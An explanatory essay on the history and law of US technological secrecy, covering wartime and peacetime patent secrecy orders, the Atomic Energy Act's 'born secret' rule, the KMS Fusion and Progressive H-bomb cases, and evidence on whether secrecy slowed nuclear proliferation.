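Critics have long predicted that secrecy would push firms out of sensitive fields. Officials warned of this in 1945, as did associations of patent owners and lawyers in 2012, when the Patent Office asked whether it should also keep economically important inventions secret. Gross tested the prediction on the Second World War orders. Using government archives, he identified 8,475 of the roughly 11,200 applications ordered secret and found that 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He compared these patents with others of the same class and year, including 13,131 that officials had reviewed for secrecy but left open. He excluded Manhattan Project patents.

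Comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading because officials chose the more important inventions to keep secret. The secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations from later patents as others of the same class and year. Citations are a rough measure of follow-on invention, since examiners list the earlier patents closest to a new one. To avoid this bias, Gross used the sudden end of the programme in November 1945. An invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months, so he could test whether longer secrecy did more damage.

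Among firms without contracts from the wartime research agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than patents that officials had reviewed and left open. Secret patents filed in 1945 were more likely to be cited, by about the same margin. Government contractors' patents showed no such pattern, and Gross found no significant effect in the sample as a whole. The loss of citations was also temporary. Patents kept secret longer received fewer citations from inventions filed three or four years later, but not from those filed long afterwards.

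The effect on the firms lasted longer. A firm whose wartime applications in a field were all secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than a firm with hardly any secret applications there, relative to their records in the early 1930s. The drop was 40 points for firms without research contracts and 67 for small firms, and some of it persisted to 1960. Gross cannot be certain whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped patenting, but he leans towards the first because large firms, which are more likely to switch to trade secrets, were less affected.

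Gross tested whether secrecy kept products off the market by searching the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 technical word stems from wartime chemical patents. About 10 per cent of the stems from ordinary patents appeared in a given catalogue, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. The evidence covers only one firm, and Gross notes that other companies may have sold substitutes.

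He also found that the secrecy held. He traced 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. In other patents and in books, the stems from secret patents were no more common than the rest until 1945, when their use jumped. But official censorship was also suppressing news of radar and other subjects, so patent secrecy can't fully explain the result. The lack of published information also doesn't prove that the enemy was ignorant. By May 1943 German engineers had rebuilt and analysed a captured British radar set. The case for secrecy is stronger for a coating that hid objects from radar, which Otto Halpern developed with Du Pont. In 1945 an American reviewer noted that Germany had tried for the same result and fallen well short, and recommended keeping the patent applications secret.

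Gross's wartime results may not hold in peacetime. Between 2005 and 2015 the Patent Office issued about one order for every 5,000 applications, so few firms today would abandon a field for fear of one. But the wartime firms without contracts, which bore most of the harm, resemble today's John Does. The total loss to American invention may have been small even during the war, because the fields with the most secrecy were growing quickly before and after it.

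In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) studied peacetime secrecy orders, using patents filed between 1982 and 2000 whose orders agencies later lifted. Because nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, they examined the older patents that the secret ones had cited. They compared 505 older patents cited by inventions that stayed secret for more than three years with 1,244 cited by open inventions, matched on technical class, filing year and number of citations up to the date of the order.

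During the secrecy period, the older patents that secret inventions built on received 1.35 fewer citations each, a fall of 41 per cent against an average of 3.3. The fall was 45 per cent when citations were counted up to five years after publication. A statistical model better suited to counts gave falls of 29 and 33 per cent respectively. The loss appeared mainly among inventors more than 500 kilometres away, who presumably relied more on published descriptions than nearby inventors did.

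A fall of 41 per cent seems large to attribute to the disappearance of one later patent. Research that leads to secret inventions may already have been heading in a direction that few civilians would follow. De Rassenfosse and colleagues tested for this using secrecy orders that lasted less than a year, too short to delay publication, and found no fall. That makes the direction of the research a less likely explanation, though inventions released within a year were probably less sensitive.

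The study leaves out all inventions still under an order, which may well be the most sensitive, and it does not separate private inventors from contractors. It also counts only citations from American patent owners, so the fall in citations shows how secrecy hurt inventors at home but not whether it slowed anyone abroad. De Rassenfosse and colleagues nonetheless take the fall as a sign that the Act succeeds in hiding technology.

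## How did the Atomic Energy Act come to cover knowledge produced by private people?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts nuclear information without requiring officials to first review it and decide that publishing it would harm the country, as they must with an invention before a patent secrecy order takes effect. People therefore call such information "born secret", though the phrase does not appear in the Act. The Act does not mention private researchers either, and lawyers have argued since 1947 about whether Congress meant to include them.

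### What Congress passed in 1946

Senator Brien McMahon introduced the first bill on 20 December 1945. It separated basic scientific information, which anyone could publish, from "related technical information", which a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission could restrict under the existing espionage law. Many leading nuclear scientists wanted basic research freed from wartime controls, and Enrico Fermi warned that the United States would otherwise lose its scientific lead.

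Over the next four months the senators working on the bill grew more cautious. Early in 1946 they learned that Soviet spies had targeted atomic projects in the United States and Canada. They also had trouble separating science from technology. In April they gave up trying, renamed the section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information", and created the category of Restricted Data. This covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that fuels bombs and reactors), and on using that material to produce power. Data could leave the category only if the Commission determined that publication would not harm national defence.

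Many members of the House thought this was too lax. Conservatives called the bill a plot to give the bomb's secret to the Soviet Union, according to a study by Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, that the House Committee on Government Operations printed in 1980. One motion to send the bill back to committee failed by nine votes. President Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

The Act also made the government the owner of all fissionable material and barred patents on inventions useful only for producing it or for making weapons. Because private firms could not lawfully own the material, they had little chance to produce nuclear secrets of their own.

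Elsewhere in government, information was open until an official classified it. Quist points out in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that under the Act, officials can only take information out of the protected category, not put it in. When the Commission took over from the Army in January 1947, it therefore had to review hundreds of thousands of wartime documents before releasing them, and it released little for more than a year. In August 1948 it opened mathematics, instruments and most physical and biological research. But research on the fission process, uranium and plutonium stayed closed, so nobody could do open work on reactors.

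### Did Congress mean to include private work?

McMahon's committee had at least heard from Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, that the Espionage Act did not stop people from passing on militarily valuable information that private persons had discovered or developed. The committee then wrote "all data" into the bill, with no exception for private work.

In July 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark told the Commission there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic development, whether or not the government sponsored it. He admitted that applying the Act to private work raised difficulties, and suggested adding words such as "whatever the source or origin" to remove doubt. The Commission sent his letter to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised the Commission for Congress, but the committee did nothing.

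In 1967, the atomic energy committee of the New York City Bar Association argued instead that nobody in Congress had clearly identified the control of private data as an issue in 1946 or 1954, because important private research began only later. Patterson's testimony suggests that this is slightly overstated. But he was describing a weakness in an older law, and the committee found no discussion of how the new one would affect a scientist with no government ties.

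Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, had made a more technical objection in 1965. One section of the Act told the Commission to control Restricted Data, but Barrett read it as a statement of policy that granted no power. The sections that did grant power dealt with contractors, licensees and people who received data through authorised work. Barrett thought that controlling private ideas was a drastic step and that Congress would have mentioned it. Franklin Parks, a lawyer for the Commission, conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit". But he replied that Barrett had ignored the mood of 1946, when the overriding aim was to protect the secret of the bomb, and that the information sections had to be read together.

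Hewlett argues that the senators behind the born-secret rule were describing the situation they saw, since in 1946 the government already held and classified practically everything the definition covered. That seems the best reading of the evidence. Congress wanted tight control and chose words broad enough to bind private people, but it probably never considered what would happen when they made discoveries of their own.

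The Commission acted on the broad reading as early as March 1950, when it asked *Scientific American* to cut passages from the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed, according to Quist. But Bethe had worked on the wartime bomb, so the episode did not settle whether the Act applied to someone who had never seen a government secret.

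### The 1954 revision

At first, firms got nuclear information by working as Commission contractors or, from 1951, by joining study groups on reactors, under agreements that bound them to the Commission's security rules. By 1953 industry wanted much wider access. J. G. Beckerley, the Commission's director of classification, told the Joint Committee that even power stations raised security questions, because reactors could produce material for weapons and information about them could reveal how much material the country could make. But he also said it was pointless to withhold data that other countries had published.

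Oscar Ruebhausen, who spoke for a New York bar committee, wanted Congress to reverse the presumption that atomic data were secret. Data would be "born free" unless they fell into categories that Congress had listed, such as weapons, or the Commission found a positive reason to keep them secret. He thought that secrecy on this scale came from the fright that fission had caused in 1945, and pointed out that nobody treated electronics or aircraft this way, though they mattered just as much to defence.

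President Eisenhower asked for changes in February 1954, arguing that the old restrictions assumed an American monopoly on atomic weapons that no longer existed. The new Act, which he signed on 30 August, let private companies build and run reactors under licence. The government kept ownership of the nuclear material until 1964, when Congress allowed private ownership, according to the *Review of Accountability Controls*.

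Congress did not adopt Ruebhausen's proposal. The definition of Restricted Data still began with "all data", and Congress still did not specify whose. The wording changed as follows:

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons | "manufacture or utilization" | "design, manufacture, or utilization" |
| The material | production of "fissionable material" | production of "special nuclear material" |
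| Its use | in the production of "power" | in the production of "energy" |
| When the Commission may release data | when publication would not be "adversely affecting" defence and security | when publication would pose no "undue risk" to them |

The change to "undue risk" had the greatest effect. The 1946 test for release was hard to meet because almost any nuclear fact might help somebody, while the new standard let officials weigh a small danger against the benefits of publication. The 1954 Act also required the Commission to keep reviewing what it could release. Once the Commission opened a subject, later discoveries in that subject were open from the start. The House bill would have let secrecy lapse after three years unless the Commission made a specific finding to extend it, but that provision did not become law.

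The Commission could also move information out of Restricted Data without publishing it. If the Commission and the Defense Department agreed that certain data mainly concerned the military use of weapons, they could protect it as ordinary defence information. Officials call this Formerly Restricted Data, which is misleading because the information is still secret.

The new patent rules barred patents only on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. An inventor could patent an invention that also had other uses, but the patent gave no rights over its use in weapons. Anyone who made a nuclear invention had to report it to the Commission or apply for a patent within 90 days. The Commission could also declare an important patent to be "affected with the public interest" and license it to other firms, which would pay the owner a reasonable royalty.

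In April 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission began issuing access permits, which let businesses see Restricted Data on civilian uses of atomic energy if they followed its security rules. Quist notes that the 1954 Act did not expressly provide for these permits, so the Commission relied on its administrative powers. The Commission also created a limited clearance for people who needed only the less sensitive material. It reported rising numbers of applications in early 1956, both to build and run reactors and to see classified information.

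Critics still thought the rule was holding the industry back. In 1956 a panel led by Robert McKinney, which had studied peaceful uses of the atom for the Joint Committee, recommended limiting the born-secret idea to weapons. V. Lawrence Parsegian, a professor of nuclear engineering, told the committee in 1957 that secret reactor technology had produced surprisingly few patentable ideas. He blamed both secrecy and the Act's special patent rules, but offered no comparison that would separate their effects. His point about foreign patents was stronger, because Americans could not apply abroad without disclosing the invention.

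K. E. Fields, the Commission's general manager, defended the existing system. He argued that if reactor technology lost its special status, the Defense Department could classify whatever it developed under the ordinary secrecy system. The Commission, a civilian agency, would then lose its nearly exclusive power to decide what the public could see.

### Gas centrifuges

In 1960 several American companies proposed to develop gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Enriched uranium fuels both reactors and bombs. The Hiroshima bomb had used it, so the military value of enrichment was already proven. Nobody yet knew whether centrifuges would work cheaply or whether private American research would make much difference.

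The companies mostly had commercial plans rather than discoveries of their own. Private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent work that made the process attractive. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) show that officials worried a country could build a secret plant without great difficulty. Brazil had already bought several machines, and the Archive describes the West German and Dutch programmes as "completely uncontrolled" at the time. American secrecy would be of little use if German or Dutch firms published their results, so Washington sought an understanding on secrecy with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Burr dates the understanding from 1960 in *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*.

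The Commission could not simply turn the American companies away, because American foreign policy called for capturing the world market in nuclear technology and a ban would have left that market to Europeans. Its staff suggested giving companies access permits to use the Commission's secret centrifuge data. In return, each company would accept the security rules, hand over all the technical data it produced and license its inventions to the government for a royalty.

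But the staff saw that a company that did not want the government's data could avoid all these obligations by refusing the permit. In November 1960 they proposed applying the rules to centrifuge work whether or not a firm wanted official data. Several companies questioned the need for secrecy and the government's claim on their results. The Commission added a sentence confirming that the terms applied either way, and the rule took effect in April 1961. The Commission was treating private centrifuge research as Restricted Data without openly announcing that private research could fall into that category.

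By late 1963 the staff thought the rule was too narrow. Some firms had contracts abroad for nuclear devices that the rule did not clearly cover. Others were developing equipment for unrelated purposes that could also help make weapons material. Many of the engineers had worked on secret government projects, and the staff feared that relaxing the rules would encourage more of them to take their ideas to private employers.

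The staff drafted a second regulation, Part 26, for what they eventually called "Private Restricted Data". It covered information from people who had never been connected with government atomic work, and required them to get a permit before passing it on. The staff also proposed removing centrifuges from the access programme. The Commission's contractors were now well ahead of private industry, so sharing data with companies had become riskier and less useful to the government. Firms could continue their own centrifuge research under Part 26 but would receive no government data on the subject.

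The staff also considered banning private people from sharing or receiving any Restricted Data on centrifuges. They rejected the ban because it would raise too strong a question of whether the government was taking property without compensation. Parks concluded that the milder rules were a reasonable use of government power and that the government would owe no compensation.

The Commission showed its draft first to the Atomic Industrial Forum, which represented the large utilities and equipment makers. The Forum's members worried mainly that the Commission would fail to protect their trade secrets from competitors, and the staff changed the draft to suit them. The public got to comment only in 1967, after the Justice Department had accepted a version without specific references to criminal penalties. The New York bar committee then argued that the rule exceeded the Commission's authority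 and violated constitutional protections of free speech and due process. The American Civil Liberties Union called it a prior restraint. The Commission published a narrower draft that December, which met similar objections. In January 1969 the commissioners sent the legal questions out for further study, and they never adopted the rule.

The Commission ended most of the private research without it, by asking four companies with access permits in the mid-to-late 1960s to stop their work on centrifuges. Quist reports that all four complied. These firms had already accepted the Commission's terms, so their compliance is weak evidence of its power over anyone who had not. The access programme still exists, and as of July 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 725* lists centrifuge information among the data that permit holders may obtain. Under the current terms in the eCFR,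 the Energy Department generally waives the rights that the Act might give it in inventions resulting from access.

### KMS Fusion

KMS Industries was a Michigan research company run by Keeve Siegel, a physics professor turned entrepreneur. Its consultant Keith Brueckner, a theoretical physicist at the University of California, San Diego, thought lasers could cause fusion, the joining of light atoms that releases energy in the sun and in hydrogen bombs. Siegel and Brueckner hoped to build small power reactors.

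It is hard to say how private the idea was. Brueckner had consulted at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory, in 1953, and the Commission had sent him to a fusion conference in the Soviet Union in 1968. He told the historian Alex Wellerstein in *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008) that a Commission grant funded his first calculations. Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which reports a lecture by Wellerstein, attributes the money to the Defense Department. Either way, KMS began with a publicly funded result from a man who knew how hydrogen bombs worked.

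In October 1969 Brueckner told the government about his progress, and officials ordered him and Siegel to stop. They thought the idea was too close to the hydrogen bomb and that Brueckner was profiting from knowledge he had gained as a government contractor. When the two men persisted, officials threatened Brueckner with jail for possessing nuclear weapons technology. Siegel told newspapers that the government was silencing his company.

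The dispute was also about who had the idea first. John Nuckolls of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had been working secretly on laser fusion since 1960. A Los Alamos scientist accused Brueckner of stealing the idea. Brueckner told Wellerstein that he had not known of any such work, but accepted that his knowledge of the bomb had probably influenced his designs.

The unfinished Part 26 would have given the Commission a procedure for this case. Without it, the Commission used a type of contract from the 1950s under which the government paid nothing and the company accepted control over what it could disclose. Brueckner credited the agreement to a meeting with Glenn Seaborg, the Commission's chairman. His own papers suggest that all participants had to be American citizens who had not worked on military laser projects, though he did not remember those conditions. KMS Fusion, a new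 subsidiary, opened in 1971 with money from Siegel and an oil company and hired about 40 scientists.

In 2008 Brueckner called the Commission strict but fair and said it had delayed him by only a few months. Wellerstein noted that letters from the time gave a different impression. The letters are better evidence of how the dispute felt, but they do not show that Brueckner was wrong about the length of the delay.

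In May 1972 the Commission let Nuckolls describe laser fusion at a public conference, and he published an outline in *Nature* that September. Scienceline calls this a huge blow to KMS because competitors could now enter the field. Brueckner was upset that Nuckolls had said things he himself could not say because they were classified. The Commission funded the laboratory that competed with KMS and also controlled what KMS could publish, so it decided when each side could speak. It may have had good reasons to open the subject in 1972, but KMS had no say in the timing.

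KMS still beat the government laboratories to the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States, a sign that some atoms had fused, on 1 May 1974. According to *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (Staats, 1978), a review by the head of Congress's audit office, the company had paid for all its work privately until then. Soon afterwards it asked for federal money. Siegel had a fatal stroke in 1975 while asking the Joint Committee for support. By February 1978 the company had received about $22 million in federal funding, mainly to make fuel targets and run experiments in support of the national laboratories.

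KMS would probably have failed to get fusion power from lasers even without secrecy. Its early calculations underestimated the laser energy needed to ignite the fuel by a factor of about a thousand, and Brueckner said he left in 1974 because the theory was missing something important. Staats found that the company's laser could reach only about a quarter of its predicted power. The government laboratories had far more money, and they did not get fusion power from lasers in those years either.

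A secrecy order and then the Atomic Energy Act held up Brueckner's patent. He applied in July 1970, and the secrecy order covered his application from that October until October 1974. The Patent Office then rejected it because it considered his fuel pellet an atomic weapon, which the Act barred anyone from patenting. In 1980 an appeals court reversed the rejection because the pellet also had uses outside weapons. The Energy Department, which had inherited the Commission's powers over nuclear information, supported Brueckner. The patent was issued in October 1981, seven years after he left KMS, which owned the rights.

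### Who decides what is secret?

The government has argued that the law should cover private work because a working bomb design is as useful to a foreign state when it comes from an independent physicist as when it comes from a spy. It also argued that automatic secrecy, known as the born-secret rule, gave officials time to assess an idea before its author disclosed it. In June 1980 the Energy Department told the House Committee on Government Operations that the rule was as vital in an age of terrorism and nuclear proliferation as it had been after the Second World War.

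That argument is stronger for weapons than for reactors, though the 1946 Act covered both equally broadly. It also depends on foreigners being unable to make the same discovery. The Senate committee that wrote the Act expected secrecy to give only temporary protection. It described the secrets in its report as matters of science that other nations would discover, because "the book of nature is open to careful, painstaking readers the world over". If one independent researcher can work something out, another probably can too, so a private discovery gives little reason to expect a secret to last.

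The main objection is that nobody tells researchers when their work falls under the Act. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told the Joint Committee in 1957 that in practice only the Commission's declassification officials knew for certain what was open. He said outsiders dared to publish only what they knew to be stale. A person who receives a secrecy order knows which invention it covers, but someone who works out a new fact about weapons may have no warning and could break the law by telling a colleague.

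The Commission published lists of open subjects, and Fields was right that a researcher who stayed within them was safe. But the lists were least useful for new ideas, whose classification was hardest to predict, so a careful researcher had to ask the Commission about them. When Brueckner asked, officials ordered him to stop work. Anyone who knew of his case had a reason to keep quiet or work on something else.

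Since 1998, Energy Department regulations have required the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide, personally and in writing, that privately generated information is Restricted Data. The first such decision, on 26 June 2001, concerned a laser process for separating isotopes, which can be used to enrich uranium. The rule does not fit easily with the Act, under which information becomes Restricted Data without any decision. Quist similarly questions whether the Act lets an official decline to classify information when there is significant doubt about the need, as another part of the regulations seems to allow.

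## Did the born-secret rule survive a test, and did it keep secrets?

Quist notes that the government has sued only once to enforce the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rule against a private party that would not comply. The 1979 lawsuit concerned a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb and ended before an appeals court could decide it. The rule is still law, but nobody knows how much of it the courts would uphold.

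### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

Howard Morland was a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. He had taken a few science courses in college and had never had access to classified material, according to a Harvard Crimson editorial supporting the magazine. *AI "Born Secret"?*, a legal analysis by Zhang and Henderson at Princeton, reports that he interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and combined what he learned. By the end of February 1979 he had finished an article describing how a hydrogen bomb works, called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It".

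On 27 February the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent a copy of the article to the Energy Department and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They concluded that a significant part of the text was Restricted Data. An assistant secretary, Duane Sewell, offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine replied on 7 March that it would publish the article as written unless a court stopped it, and the government sued the next day.

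Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, temporarily banned publication on 9 March, and on 26 March he extended the ban until the lawsuit was over. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, wrote that as far as he knew no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

The government argued that a writer could create a secret by combining public facts. In *'Born Classified'*, a newspaper column written during the case, Goodale (1979) called the government's legal theory unique. Officials had to show only that the information met the Act's definition and that the publisher had the state of mind the law required, not that anyone had classified or leaked the information. James Goodale had been the New York Times's chief lawyer in 1971, when the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

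The magazine answered that any diligent reader could find the information and that other nations already had it or could get it. The government responded with a sworn statement from Hans Bethe, the physicist whose own 1950 article the Atomic Energy Commission had cut that year. Bethe did not believe that scientists outside the weapons programme knew the design concepts Morland described. The defence's expert, Theodore Postol, had used Bethe's article as a source.

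Warren sided with Bethe on the facts. He conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of resourceful scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys. Only five countries had the bomb 26 years after the first American test, which he took as a sign that the information was hard to get. That inference is weak because the need for a large industry would explain the small number just as well.

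Warren relied on *Near v. Minnesota*, a 1931 case in which the Supreme Court said that a government at war might stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. He thought Morland's technical passages were comparable. He considered the Pentagon Papers different because they were history, publishing them threatened little more than embarrassment, and no statute had covered them. He reasoned that wrongly banning Morland's article would seriously damage press freedom, but wrongly refusing to ban it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

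This comparison, which Warren called the "disparity of risk", weighs how bad each mistake would be, with little regard for how likely it is. A judge could use it to ban almost any new publication about nuclear weapons. The troopship analogy is also loose. An enemy who learns a sailing date can sink the ship that week, while a country that learned something from Morland would still have needed years to build a bomb. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Brennan wanted proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause a comparable disaster. Warren did find that publication would do direct, immediate and irreparable damage, but the damage he described was that some countries could build hydrogen bombs sooner. In Warren's favour, a court can lift a ban later but can't recall a published article, and his order let the magazine print everything except the technical passages.

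Warren did not want to issue the injunction. He offered the parties mediation by two weapons scientists, two representatives of the media and a lawyer or retired judge, an idea that grew out of a brief from the Federation of American Scientists. At least one side did not accept, and he issued the injunction the same day. He had noticed that much of the press was also uneasy about the case, because editors feared that the higher courts would agree with him and set a lasting precedent.

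### How the secret got out

The defendants then discovered that the government had already made the secret public. Two of its weapons reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years, and the government agreed that one of them revealed everything it had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. GAO's *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979), a report by Congress's audit office, traced the error to a programme that had taken short cuts to declassify nearly 1.5 million documents between 1971 and 1976. When officials rechecked one group of documents, they found they had wrongly released about 6 per cent, according to *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979).

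On 15 June Warren refused to lift the injunction. He reasoned that an official's mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and that he could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read them. He was treating secrecy as a legal status, though a foreign government would have cared only whether anyone could read the reports in the library. He dismissed the newspaper and magazine articles that had appeared since March as speculation. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, an entry in a university encyclopedia of the First Amendment, reports that the government classified his opinion and did not let the defendants read it.

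Meanwhile, physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. The *Madison Press Connection* published Hansen's letter in September, and several other papers threatened to print it too. The government dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit had already heard arguments, but its 1 October entry in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) consists of the single word "dismissed". *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November.

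The lawsuit very likely spread the information faster than the magazine would have alone, because physicists and reporters across the country learned from it that there was a secret to find. Nobody has publicly shown that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, though a government that had used it would be unlikely to say so.

### What the courts never decided

Zhang and Henderson note that Warren's ruling does not bind other courts. By withdrawing, the government avoided an appeals court decision on whether Congress meant the Act to cover private work and whether the Constitution allows it.

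Relyea, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, wrote *Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy* soon after the case. The paper separates three powers the government has claimed, which are to take private papers, to stop people from passing information on, and to stop them from publishing it. In 1978 Dmitri Rotow, a 22-year-old economics student at Harvard, wrote a long report on atomic bombs, mostly from material in the Library of Congress. Energy Department officials told him that the report contained Restricted Data and that he had to protect it. He objected at first, then handed it over for storage. Relyea doubts that the Act gave officials the power to take it.

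Relyea thinks the government's legal case is strongest on publication. Witnesses and members of Congress used "communicate" and "publish" interchangeably in discussing the 1946 bill, so the ban on communicating Restricted Data probably extends to printing it. But nothing suggests that Congress expected officials to use the Act's injunction clause against the press. Relyea also thinks the rule is probably unconstitutionally broad, because it covers all atomic energy information, including information whose release would harm nobody.

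At hearings in 1980, Energy Department witnesses conceded that the Act does not forbid possessing Restricted Data. The House Committee on Government Operations concluded that private citizens did not have to submit their work for clearance. People commit a crime only if they disclose the data intending to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that disclosure will do so. In principle this protects innocent researchers, but Zhang and Henderson argue that Warren inferred the publishers had such reason from his finding that the information was dangerous, without examining what they intended.

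Lawyers still treat the rule as usable, and Zhang and Henderson think it may reach the output of AI models. Congress also still protects Restricted Data. A December 2025 law, *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025) in the U.S. Code, requires the Energy Department to check documents containing national security information for such data before releasing them. The department has quietly used its power over private work more than once. After Secrecy News called its 2001 decision on a laser enrichment process unique, the department's classification director said he knew of at least one other case, which also involved lasers.

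*The First Amendment and the End of the World* (Harris, 2007) proposed replacing the broad born-secret rule with one limited to the most dangerous information. Officials would need a warrant before seizing anything, and a court would review the seizure quickly. A court today would probably allow a similarly narrow ban on a workable weapon design but hesitate to enforce the rule against everything it covers. That prediction rests on one trial judge's ruling and the absence of another lawsuit in the more than four decades since.

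### Did secrecy delay anyone?

The Act controlled both knowledge and materials, and whether it worked is a separate question for each. A country that knows how a bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and making them requires reactors or enrichment plants.

Perhaps the best evidence that hiding an idea hindered a rival comes from before the Act, when scientists were censoring themselves. In April 1940 Admiral Bowen, an observer on the government's uranium committee, told physicists to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing. One of the papers they held back showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that it would not, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Quist thinks their programme might have gone very differently if they had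 seen the American result. But it might still have failed, because Germany spent far less on the bomb than the United States did.

The government's own secrets leaked more. By the end of the war the Manhattan Project had 485 security staff, who had investigated more than 1,500 disclosures to unauthorised people and about 100 suspected cases of espionage, according to Relyea. They missed Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, who gave Soviet intelligence detailed information about the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Historians usually estimate that spying saved it a year or two.

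If so, perfect secrecy about the design would have delayed a country with excellent physicists and a huge state programme by roughly a year or two, which may be worthwhile. But the Soviet programme also had to find uranium and build the plants to process it, and stolen documents were of limited help with that. The born-secret rule would not have stopped Fuchs, who was already breaking ordinary secrecy laws.

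British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb under an agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt, but the 1946 Act cut them off by forbidding the exchange of Restricted Data with other countries. Attlee's government secretly decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb. William Penney, who had been at Los Alamos, led the design work, and Britain tested the weapon off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952.

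The cut-off therefore failed to keep Britain from getting the bomb, and it strengthened the argument for an independent one by making American help unavailable. It probably slowed Britain's program and made it more expensive, since the country had to build its own reactors and plants. The British case is a poor test of whether secrecy keeps people ignorant, though, because Penney and his colleagues had brought much of the knowledge home. Congress loosened the ban slightly in 1951 to allow the sharing of some information on reactors and nuclear materials. After Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, the two countries resumed full cooperation on weapons in 1958.

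### Three physicists and a library

The Livermore weapons laboratory in California tested secrecy directly in the Nth Country Experiment, named after the question of which country would be next to get the bomb. Its managers wanted to know whether a few capable physicists, working only from open literature, could design a weapon that would give a small nation real influence abroad. They chose young physicists with new doctorates and little or no experience in nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

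The managers let the physicists ask for unclassified technical help and computing, but allowed them to communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that no one's facial expression could reveal that they were on the right track. The physicists held security clearances because any weapon design they produced would be born secret.

The laboratory had planned for the work to take one year, but it took nearly three, and about three person-years of effort, to reach a hypothetical test in April 1967. The National Security Archive reports that the two remaining physicists spent months briefing officials around the country before they learned whether their design would have worked. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, then told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

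This is strong evidence that by the mid-1960s secrecy no longer kept the basic idea of an atomic bomb from a determined small team. It is weaker evidence about what tighter secrecy could have done, because the Atomic Energy Commission had by then spent well over a decade releasing information on reactors and nuclear physics. Unlike the wartime scientists, the physicists also knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Frank said they were in the top quarter of American physics graduates, and he doubted that just any three physicists could have done it.

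The physicists designed a weapon on paper, but nobody built it. They assumed that their imaginary country had the necessary factories. According to one appendix, a plant to produce the material would cost about $60 million, employ several hundred people and cost around $10 million a year to run. The physicists also concluded that they could not design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing one, so the experiment did not show that the secret at issue in Morland's case was equally easy to work out.

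Amateurs produced bomb designs more quickly, but those designs may not have worked. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper to show how easy it was, and Zhang and Henderson report that the government classified his work. His design is much weaker evidence than the Livermore experiment because no comparable laboratory judged it.

### Materials and know-how

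Frank was more cautious. He disagreed with the popular idea that a secret could pass to another country on a few sheets of paper, because understanding is much harder to transfer than blueprints. Engineers learn much of weapons work by doing it alongside experienced colleagues, and little of this is written down. A country that has a paper design therefore still has work to do before it has a weapon, and controls on people and equipment can slow that work.

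Controls on materials probably did more than secrecy to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive calls access to weapons material the most significant barrier to that spread, though it still defends special protection for weapon designs. Loosening controls on materials could have serious consequences. The 1954 Act let the United States help other countries build reactors, relying on safeguards to prevent military use, and Quist reads it as implicitly accepting that some of those countries might make weapons. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran on American heavy water.

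Secrecy about how to make bomb material may also be worth more than secrecy about the weapon. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium. Pakistan still needed years of work and a network of foreign suppliers to turn the plans into bombs. The American officials who had worried about Dutch and German centrifuges in 1960 were right about the danger, but rules on private research in the United States could not have prevented a theft in the Netherlands.

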